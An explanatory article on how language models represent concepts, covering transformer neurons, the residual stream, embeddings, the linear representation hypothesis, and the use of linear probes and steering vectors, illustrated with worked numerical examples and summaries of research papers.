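# How language models represent concepts: neuron activations, vector embeddings and the methods used to read them

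## What are neurons, activations and embeddings?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write an answer by making that estimate, adding one piece of text and repeating the process. Inside the network the text exists only as lists of numbers, which the network mostly multiplies and adds. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies what those numbers stand for and how the network computes with them. Its basic terms are confusing because popular accounts often call any number inside a model a neuron, and specialists use "embedding" for three different objects.

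A language model's weights are numbers that it learns during training and that then stay fixed, whatever the user types. Its activations are numbers that it computes anew for each input. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. The easiest way to see what weights and activations do is to follow the short prompt "Michael Jordan plays" through a transformer.

### Tokens and vectors

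A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the tokens here are "Michael", "Jordan" and "plays". The model stores a list of numbers, called a token embedding, for each token in the vocabulary, and it looks up the three lists it needs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the larger model, V4-Pro, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and uses 7,168 numbers for each. Its lookup table therefore holds roughly 900 million numbers. The embedding for "Jordan" is the same whether the text is about the basketball player or the country.

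A list of numbers like this is a vector, and three operations on vectors recur throughout the field. The vectors a = (2, 1, 2) and b = (2, 2, 1) can illustrate them.

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The length of a is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and b also has length 3. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so a · b = 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of both lengths, here 8 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.89. It ranges from −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, to 1, for vectors that point the same way. The vector c = (1, 2, −2) gives a · c = 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so a and c are at right angles and have a cosine similarity of zero.

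Doubling b to (4, 4, 2) doubles the dot product to 16 but leaves the cosine at 0.89, because cosine similarity ignores length. This is why researchers like to use it to compare vectors. The model's own arithmetic consists mostly of dot products, which depend on length.

### The residual stream

From the lookup onwards the model keeps one running vector for each token. This is the residual stream, and for each token it starts out as the token embedding. The model then passes it through a stack of layers (61 of them in DeepSeek-V4-Pro), each of which contains an attention block followed by an MLP block. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a simple kind of neural network. If h is the running vector, a layer makes two updates:

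h ← h + attention(h)

h ← h + MLP(h)

Each of the two blocks computes a vector from h and adds it to h, so the vector after ten layers is the original embedding plus twenty additions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and whatever a block adds stays available to all later blocks unless one of them cancels it.

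Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. Without it (and without MLPs) the model could predict the next token only from the current one, and Elhage and colleagues showed that the best such a model can do is to learn which token tends to follow which, "Obama" after "Barack" for instance. An attention block contains many heads that work in parallel. For each token t, a head multiplies h by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query of the current token with the key of each token s up to and including that one:

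weight(t, s) = softmax(q_t · k_s / √d)

Here d is the length of the query list, often 64 or 128 numbers, and softmax turns scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If a head at the token "Jordan" computes a scaled score of 2 for "Michael" and 0 for "Jordan" itself, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. The head mixes the two value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by an output matrix and adds the result to the vector for "Jordan". That vector can now carry the information that the previous word was "Michael", which the token embedding could not.

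After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final token, "plays", to score every token in the vocabulary. Each token has its own row in a second table, the unembedding matrix, and its score, or logit, is the dot product of that row with the final vector (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025, *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*). Suppose the final vector is (2, 1, 2) and the rows are (1, 0, 2) for "basketball", (2, 1, −1) for "chess" and (0, 2, 0) for "the". The logits are then 6, 3 and 2, which softmax turns into probabilities of 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. A real model does the same with a hundred thousand rows or more.

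The two update formulas leave out one step. Actual models normalise h before each block, so the attention update is h ← h + attention(norm(h)), and the MLP update changes in the same way. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root of its mean squared entry and then applies learned scaling. Before that scaling, (2, 1, 2) and (4, 2, 4) both become about (1.15, 0.58, 1.15). Each block therefore receives the direction of h but almost no information about its length. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a side effect in which the running vector grows longer with depth and any single layer's contribution becomes a smaller share of it.

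Several recent models depart from the plain sum. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel vectors per token. Learned weights blend the four into a single vector of ordinary width before each block, then distribute the block's output back over the four. Kimi's developers proposed Attention Residuals, in which each block receives a weighted mixture of the token embedding and the earlier blocks' outputs. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the equations, in which a softmax over depth supplies the weights, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a model that uses a memory-saving version. In such models, each block still takes in one vector per token, but "the running sum of everything so far" describes that vector only approximately.

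### Neurons

Neurons, in the strict sense, sit inside the MLP blocks. The usual modern form of the block is the gated MLP, which Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, write as

MLP(h) = W_down(σ(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

The matrices W_gate and W_up each turn h into a new list with one number per neuron. The function σ, here Swish, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. W_down converts the resulting product back to the width of the residual stream. Each neuron consists of three vectors of weights: a row of W_gate, a row of W_up and a column of W_down.

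Suppose a neuron receives h = (2, 1, 2), ignoring normalisation, and its gate row is (0.5, 0, 0.5). Their dot product is 2, which Swish turns into 1.76. The neuron's up row is (0, 1, 1), and its dot product with h is 3. Multiplying 1.76 by 3 gives 5.28. The neuron's column in W_down is (0, 0, 0.5), so the neuron adds (0, 0, 2.64) to the residual stream. If the gate's dot product were −4, Swish would return −0.07 and the neuron would add almost nothing. If the up row gave −3, the product would be −5.28 and the neuron would subtract its column instead of adding it. This is why some researchers interpret the positive and negative poles of a neuron separately.

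Papers differ in which of these numbers they call the neuron's activation. Tang and colleagues use the gate's output, 1.76 in the example. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the full product that enters W_down, 5.28. The full product is the better choice for most purposes because it determines how much of the column the neuron adds, and with which sign.

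Older transformers had no gate. They multiplied h by one matrix, set every negative result to zero (a function called ReLU) and multiplied by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared the two designs at equal size and compute. The prediction error on held-out text, measured as log-perplexity, was 1.677 for the ReLU version and 1.636 for the gated Swish version. He offered no explanation, crediting the result to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that the gated form has since become standard in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, and starts from the premise that the theoretical reasons for its success remain poorly understood.

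Işık's Stanford slides, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, describe each unit of an older, ungated MLP as a yes-or-no test on the incoming vector. One unit tests for "Michael", another for "Jordan", and a third for "Michael Jordan". Each unit whose test is met adds its output column, and together these columns contribute "plays basketball". This fits a 2021 interpretation by Geva and colleagues, summarised in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), that neurons detect patterns in the text and promote particular vocabulary items. The slides' example is simplified for teaching. Real activations vary in degree, and whether a real neuron can be described this neatly has to be tested.

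Language models also have many neurons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro divides each MLP block into 385 smaller MLPs, or experts, with 3,072 neurons each, for a total of about 1.2 million neurons per layer and 72 million in the model. The model runs only seven experts per layer for each token, but these contain 21,504 neurons, which is still three times the width of the residual stream.

### Why a coordinate of the residual stream is not a neuron

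The residual stream in DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a list of 7,168 numbers. These differ from neurons because nothing in the architecture singles out the individual coordinates. Every block applies one weight matrix on the way in and another on the way out, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust all the matrices to match, and have a model that behaves identically even though every coordinate now holds a different number. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis.

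Neurons are different because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. For example, ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate (3, −1) by a quarter-turn to (1, 3), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back returns (3, −1). The results differ, so rotating a list of neurons changes what the model computes. This is some reason to expect training to line up meaningful quantities with individual neurons, and for researchers to look for them there.

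Arora and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B complete sentences such as "The parents…" with a singular or plural verb. They then looked for the smallest set of components that would preserve the model's choice when they fixed all other components of the same type at their average values. The sets of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than the sets of coordinates of the MLP's output, which is the same information after W_down has converted it to the width of the residual stream. They suspect the entry-by-entry nonlinearity causes this difference, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

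The rotation argument concerns what the architecture permits, but training can still make some coordinates special. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few residual coordinates reach values up to twenty times those of any other, which should not happen if the coordinates were arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million weights, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates. They then trained models with random rotations inserted between the stream and the blocks. These performed as well as the ordinary model, so transformers do not need special coordinates. They thought the most likely cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the stored coordinates as special, but they did not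 claim to have proved it. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the effect disappears when a simpler algorithm replaces Adam. Its models had only about 12 million weights, so the result may not hold for large ones.

Some of these outliers affect the model's predictions. Macocco and colleagues studied the last layer of eight models. In Pythia-12B, 36 of the 5,120 coordinates had extreme values for most inputs. Setting those 36 to zero reduced the accuracy of next-token prediction from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent, while zeroing 36 random coordinates made almost no difference. When the researchers kept only the 36 and zeroed the rest, the model mostly predicted very common tokens, especially "the". Three of the eight models did not fit this pattern well. A residual coordinate can therefore be meaningful, but this is an exception that researchers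 have to demonstrate case by case.

### Three things called embeddings

A token embedding is the fixed vector that the model looks up for each token at the start. It is part of the model's weights and does not depend on context, so "bank" has the same embedding whether it means the side of a river or a financial institution.

The vectors in the residual stream depend on context once attention and MLP blocks have added to them. By the middle of the network, the vector for "bank" in "the bank raised interest rates" differs from the one in "we sat on the bank and fished". Many papers also call these vectors embeddings. Elhage and colleagues prefer "residual stream", partly because a token's vector often carries information about other tokens, so it is misleading to think of it as representing only that token.

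In search engines and document databases, "embedding" means a vector that represents a whole text. A typical system runs a sentence or a page through a model and condenses the results into one vector, for example by averaging over the tokens. Developers usually train the model so that texts with related meanings have vectors with high cosine similarity. A search for "how to mend a flat tyre" can then find a page about punctured bicycle wheels, even though the two share almost no words. These vectors are useful for comparing texts, but they reveal little about how a chatbot produces its next token.

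### Where the numbers come from

Training, rather than an engineer, sets all of these weights, starting from random values. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to each next token, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. DeepSeek repeated this over 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro. The same process produces the embeddings, the attention matrices and the three vectors of each neuron, and it is guided only by how good the predictions are. If a neuron ends up with high activations on French text, that is because it helped prediction, but nothing labels the neuron as responding to French, so people have to find this out afterwards by experiment.

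Researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally, such as the language of the text or whether a sentence is a question. Işık's slides define a feature more precisely as a function that assigns a number to every input, much as the model's activations assign a vector to every input. Most researchers take a feature to correspond to a direction in the space of activations, but Arora and colleagues use the word for whatever units an analysis works with, including single neurons.

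Some neurons activate strongly on seemingly unrelated inputs, for example both legal citations and cake recipes. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Models would be easier to interpret if each neuron represented one feature. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues reported little progress in understanding MLP neurons, and they suspected that models store more features than they have dimensions. This became the common explanation for polysemantic neurons. In 2026, Cammarata challenged it, proposing that much of the apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that generalise across related patterns.

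## What does it mean when a particular combination of neurons is active?

In a local code, each neuron stands for exactly one concept, so a list of the active neurons works like a list of tags, such as French, question and legal citation. In a distributed code, each concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns for many concepts. The activation of one neuron then means little without the activations of the others.

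### Local and distributed codes

The two terms became common through connectionism, a movement in psychology and computer science that modelled thinking with networks of simple units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, granted that local codes are easier to understand and to build by hand. One of their main arguments for distributed codes was that they generalise automatically.

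Their example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. To put numbers on it, suppose that the pattern for chimpanzees over four units is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the pattern for gorillas is (1, 1, 0, 1), so the first two units represent what apes have in common. Learning the fact adds 1/3 to the weight of the connection from each active unit to an output for "likes onions", which raises the output for chimpanzees from 0 to 1. The output for gorillas, which share two of the three units, rises to 2/3 without further training. In a local code, with one unit for each animal, the output for gorillas would stay at 0 unless the designer added a mechanism that spreads activity between related units. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections weaken the connections from the two shared units, and the output comes to depend mostly on the unit that distinguishes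 chimpanzees from other apes.

The same overlap is harmful when two items are unrelated, because learning about one distorts what the network has stored about the other. Hinton and colleagues called this interference. Using patterns at right angles to each other would prevent it, but also the generalisation that overlap allows.

The network also cannot easily represent chimpanzees and onions at once if they are alternative patterns over the same units. Hinton and colleagues proposed a separate group of units for each role, one for whoever does the liking and one for the thing liked. A transformer partly avoids this problem because it keeps a separate vector for each token, but a single token's vector may still have to encode the language, topic and grammar of the text at once.

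### Reading a concept from a pattern

Suppose three neurons encode whether a text is in French and whether it is a question. Being in French adds (3, 4, 5) to their activations, and being a question adds (3, 4, −5). The last two columns give the dot product of the activations with each direction.

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Dot product with "French" | Dot product with "question" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
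| English statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French statement | 3 | 4 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| English question | 3 | 4 | −5 | 0 | 50 |
| French question | 6 | 8 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Neuron 1 has an activation of 3 for both a French statement and an English question, and neuron 2 also has equal activations for these two texts. Neuron 3 has different activations for them, but its activation is 0 for both a French question and an English statement. So no single neuron's activation is enough to tell whether a text is French. The dot product with the French direction is enough, because it is 50 for both French texts and 0 for both English ones.

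All three neurons would look polysemantic to a researcher who examined them one at a time, even though three dimensions are more than enough for two concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that directions at right angles to each other produce polysemantic neurons if they aren't lined up with the neurons. A polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't show that a model has more concepts than dimensions.

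Each dot product in the table depends on only one concept because the two directions are at right angles. If "cat" instead added (2, 1) to the activations of two neurons and "happy" added (1, 2), the dot product with the cat direction would be 5 for a text about a cat and 4 for a cheerful text with no cat in it. The vector (2, −1) would separate the two concepts much better, with a dot product of 3 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". The best vector for reading a concept can therefore differ from the vector that the concept adds.

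*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses features for "cat" and "happy" to separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. Linear accessibility means that each concept has a vector whose dot product with the activations recovers that strength, at least approximately. Linear accessibility is harder to satisfy once a model has more concepts than dimensions.

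These examples also assume that the directions are known. Someone who saw only the activations (6, 8, 0) couldn't tell whether the input was a French question or a text that expresses a third concept, with direction (3, 4, 0), at double strength. Researchers have to work out the directions by comparing many inputs.

### Word-vector arithmetic

The linear representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent concepts as directions in this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the term in 2022. Elhage and colleagues also gave a reason to expect linear representations. Neurons work by dot products, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented concept in a single step, while a more complicated encoding would require extra steps.

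The older evidence comes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from a large collection of text. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was about the same as the difference between "man" and "woman". This gave the field its most famous equation:

king − man + woman ≈ queen

To test such analogies, researchers compute the left-hand side and look for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. The usual procedure excludes the three input words from the possible answers, which is a known flaw. Suppose the vectors are (8, 1, 2) for "king", (0, 1, 2) for "man", (0, 0, 2) for "woman" and (8, −2, 2) for "queen". The left-hand side is then (8, 0, 2), whose cosine similarity is 0.99 with "king" and 0.97 with "queen". The test returns "queen" only because "king" is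 excluded. It does so even though the step from "man" to "woman" is just a third as long as the step from "king" to "queen". A correct answer may therefore show little more than that "queen" is the nearest remaining neighbour of "king".

Success also depends on the choice of analogies. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors from 2014, reportedly solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test. It solved fewer than 30 per cent on BATS, a larger and more varied collection that Gladkova and colleagues published in 2016. So word vectors contain regular differences for some relations, but the famous equation makes them look far more general than they are.

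### Park and colleagues' formal account

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, observed that researchers had been using "linear" in three senses, and worked out how the three relate. In work on word vectors, a concept is a subspace, so the differences within pairs such as king/queen and man/woman all lie along the same line. In probing, a concept is something one can measure with a weighted sum of the activations. In steering, it is something one can change by adding a vector to the activations.

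"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" considers concepts with two values, such as male and female, and defines each by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language are separable because the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot change into both languages at once.

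The account concerns the last step of the model, where the final vector h meets the unembedding vector u of each word in the vocabulary. The subspace notion is that there is a gender direction g such that

u(queen) − u(king) = α g

with some positive number α, and that the same holds for every other male/female pair, each with its own α. The measurement notion then follows in one line. After softmax, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference of their logits:

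log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · u(queen) − h · u(king) = α (h · g)

So a dot product with g measures how strongly the model favours the female word in any pair. One advantage of g over a probe trained on examples is that g comes only from pairs that differ in gender. A trained probe could use French as a sign of maleness if the French texts in its training data were mostly about men.

To intervene, we add a steering vector s to h. This changes the log ratio of "queen" to "king" by α (s · g) and the log ratio of "roi" to "king" by some multiple of s · f, where f is the English-to-French direction. If s is to make the next word female without changing its language, s · g must be positive and s · f must be zero. The dot product of s with the direction of every other concept separable from gender must also be zero. This is the same condition as for the cat and happy vectors above, so s and g generally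 point in different directions.

Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason for ordinary cosine similarities between concepts to be meaningful. Suppose the directions g and f are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. If we double the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halve the first coordinate of every h, the two directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. All the logits stay the same, so the model's predictions do too. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it cannot favour either version.

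Their solution is the causal inner product, a replacement for the dot product that makes separable concepts come out at zero. The version they use is

⟨g, f⟩ = gᵀ Σ⁻¹ f

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, a table of how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary and how the coordinates vary together. If Σ had ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere before the stretching, it now has a 4 for the first coordinate and a 1 for the second. The product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) becomes (2 × 2)/4 + (1 × −1)/1 = 0, as it was at the start. The same matrix turns a direction for measuring into a vector for steering, s = Σ⁻¹ g, so one can build both from nothing more than a list of word pairs.

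The formula assumes that, for words drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with the values of concepts separable from it. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, should reveal little about whether it refers to a woman. Even with this assumption, the formula leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of these to 1 and say they have no principle for choosing them.

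Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, extend the point about coordinates to other methods. A probe and a steering vector are both stored as lists with one number per dimension, but they change differently when the coordinates change, and converting one into the other requires an inner product. Their example is a vector that Arditi and colleagues identified as connected with whether a chatbot refuses a request. In one experiment, Arditi and colleagues added this vector to the activations, where its length matters. In another, they removed the activations' component along it, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues argue that the two results concern different mathematical objects and that calling both "the refusal direction" hides the difference.

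### Tests of the account in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested their account on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts. Of these, 22 came from BATS, four were pairs of languages, and one was the contrast between common and rare words. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from all the other pairs and checked how well the left-out pair lined up with it. Unlike in the analogy test, a word can't score well just by being close to "king". For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the pairs lined up with the shared direction much more closely than random pairs of words did.

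They also used the French-to-Spanish direction as a probe on passages from Wikipedia. It separated the two languages although they had never trained it to, while the male-to-female direction did not separate them. To test steering, they gave the model the prompt "Long live the" and added increasing amounts of the male-to-female vector. The most probable next word changed from "king" to "queen", and at the largest amount "king" was no longer among the five most probable words.

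Third, most separable concepts had causal inner products near zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional space are typically almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of only about 1/√4096, or 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, makes this objection, and Lee and colleagues cite later work in which a transformation like the one by Σ makes random vectors nearly orthogonal even where the concepts are not separable. The alignment of the left-out pairs is better evidence, because random vectors would not produce it.

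The steering result is also narrower than it might appear, because Park and colleagues added their vector at the end of the model, where the only remaining step is multiplication with the unembedding table. One can calculate from the table alone, without running the model, how much the vector will favour "queen" over "king". The experiment shows that the table has a consistent gender direction, but not that the earlier layers represent gender in the same way. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address intermediate layers.

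Several later papers loosen these restrictions. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that the original method needs pairs of single tokens, which rules out concepts that take a whole sentence to express. They estimate directions from differences between activations instead. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and other collaborators studied concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, and tested more than 900 of them in Gemma and LLaMA-3. Word pairs would not have worked for these concepts, because a word for an animal need not have a single "non-animal" counterpart.

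### The weak claim and the strong claim

Researchers don't think these results cover every concept. According to Lee and colleagues, Smith in 2024 distinguished a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent some of their features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all of them that way.

A single well-tested example is enough to establish the weak claim. The test should have two parts, which Lee and colleagues call formation and use. Formation means that some weighted sum of the activations predicts the concept, on a stated set of inputs and within a stated margin of error. Use means that changing the activations along the direction changes the output as a change in the concept would. A probe can establish only formation, since a model might contain information that it never uses (a later section explains how to check). *Do vision models know that three is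 three?* (2026), a study of image models, notes that a probe may separate the values of a concept even when no consistent direction leads from one value to another.

By this standard, the weak claim that some concepts are linear is true, but hardly anything could refute it. If a researcher finds a concept that isn't linear, defenders can reply that the claim never covered it. Showing that one concept is linear also doesn't show that another is. Lee and colleagues point out that even "gender" refers to different things in different papers. In one it is the contrast between "king" and "queen", and in another it is the bias in a sentence about a nurse.

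The strong claim, by contrast, is hard to confirm, because that would require a complete list of the features a model uses, which nobody has. A single counterexample would refute it, and there are already candidates. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction captures them. But a circle lies in a plane, and Yao and colleagues would still call a concept linear if it occupied a plane rather than a line. The strong claim is therefore false if "linear" means one direction per concept, but still open if it allows a few dimensions per concept.

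Lee and colleagues propose asking whether the encoding is linear for a given model, layer, concept and set of inputs, rather than in general. One of their examples shows why the choice of concept matters. Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they trained linear probes to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece, accuracy was only 62 to 75 per cent, which looked like evidence against linear encoding. Accuracy reached 99 per cent when the probes instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model encoded the board linearly, but in terms the researchers had not thought of at first.

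### Evidence from larger models

Most of the tests that Lee and colleagues collect are on models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's largest systems have. Researchers have reported linear directions for the latitude and longitude of places, for political perspective and for truthfulness. Templeton and colleagues found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Amplifying it made the model write more about the bridge, which was evidence that the model uses the direction as well as forming it.

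The same model can encode different kinds of facts in different ways. Merullo and colleagues found that in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, one fixed linear formula could convert the vector for a country into the vector for its capital, but no such formula worked for companies and their chief executives. Whether a formula worked depended on how often the two words had occurred together in the training data. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found the same contrast even though models knew both kinds of facts, so a lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation.

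The best layer for finding linear directions is usually in the middle of the model. Agarwal and colleagues tested six properties, including refusal and sycophancy, and found that probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. However, Park and colleagues' theorems apply to the last layer, as does the derivation of linear structure from the softmax and the training objective in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024). Lee and colleagues list as an unsolved problem why the structure is clearer in the middle layers.

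In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) compared six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, using 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset and layer, they subtracted the average activation for the undesired answers from the average for the desired ones. They then added multiples of this difference to the model's activations during a run and measured steerability, or how fast the model's preference for the desired answer rose as the multiple grew.

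Steerability varied a great deal between concepts, and one ratio predicted much of the variation. The ratio is the squared distance between the two averages, divided by the total variance of the activations around them. If the averages are 4 apart and each group has a variance of 8, the ratio is 4² / (8 + 8) = 1. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 across all six models, ranging from 0.69 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.82 in Gemma 3 12B. It was still 0.74 when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for either the dataset or the layer. These correlations don't show that better separation causes better steering, and the study did not check whether steering made the models' ordinary writing worse.

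To investigate what the ratio might measure, Bhattarai and Alhanai also generated artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. In these activations, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one. The concept was linear by construction, but noisy examples could still produce a poor estimate of its direction. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence against linear encoding, because the model may have a usable direction that the researcher's examples did not isolate.

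## How can researchers tell whether a concept is present and whether the model uses it?

Lee and colleagues' test for linear encoding has two parts, formation and use, which require different experiments. To test formation, researchers usually train a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts a labelled property from the activations. To test use, they change the activations while the model is running and see how the output changes.

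### Training a probe

Suppose researchers want to find out whether a model represents the truth of simple statements. They collect labelled examples, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" (true) and "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" (false). They run each statement through the model and save the residual stream vector h at one layer. They usually take it from the last token, because the vectors of earlier tokens can't contain information about the end of the statement. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then fit

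p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, b is a single number, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any score into a probability. With w = (1, −1), b = 0 and h = (3, 2), the score is 3 − 2 + 0 = 1 and the estimated probability that the statement is true is 0.73. The usual fitting method, logistic regression, adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

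The researchers then test the probe on statements they held back, and repeat the procedure at every layer to see where the property becomes predictable. Many papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to detecting whether statements are true in 2023.

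### Logistic regression and the difference of means

A simpler way to choose w is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. The two methods can give different directions. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to the activations and falsehood adds (−1, 0), while formal language adds (2, 2) and informal language adds (−2, −2).

| Statement | Activations | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (1, −1) |
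|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| True, informal | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False, formal | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| False, informal | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The averages are (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so their difference lies exactly along the truth direction. Used as a probe, this difference ranks only three of the four true–false pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.75, because the false formal statement scores higher than the true informal one. Logistic regression gives the direction (1, −1), which cancels out formality and separates the statements perfectly.

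The difference of means is the better choice for steering. Adding (2, 0) to the false formal statement gives (3, 2), the true formal statement. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (2, 1), which is true but only half as formal.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a similar case to explain why logistic regression can miss the direction that a concept adds. In their experiments on LLaMA-2 models, difference-of-means probes were about as accurate as other kinds, but the directions they found had more effect on the model's output.

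More recently, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two extremes, given by

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

where d is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. In the example, every entry of Σ is 4 and the formula works out to the direction (4 + λ, −4). A λ close to zero gives the probe (1, −1), and a very large λ gives the difference of means.

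They tried this on truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A stronger push also disturbs more of the model's other behaviour, so they compared directions at strengths that changed predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. Exactly which direction steered best was harder to predict. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes was 27 to 56 per cent more effective than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for probing and steering.

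### Why a high score can mislead

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself, even if the model's activations only identify the words. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and trained the probes again. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label.

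A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, which uses random labels. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, 26.0 points, the probe's selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 points and left accuracy on the real task almost unchanged.

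Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is an unnatural test of memory, because it always gives "love" the same label even though the word can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. So the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. It's a reasonable way to compare probes on the same activations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents it as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

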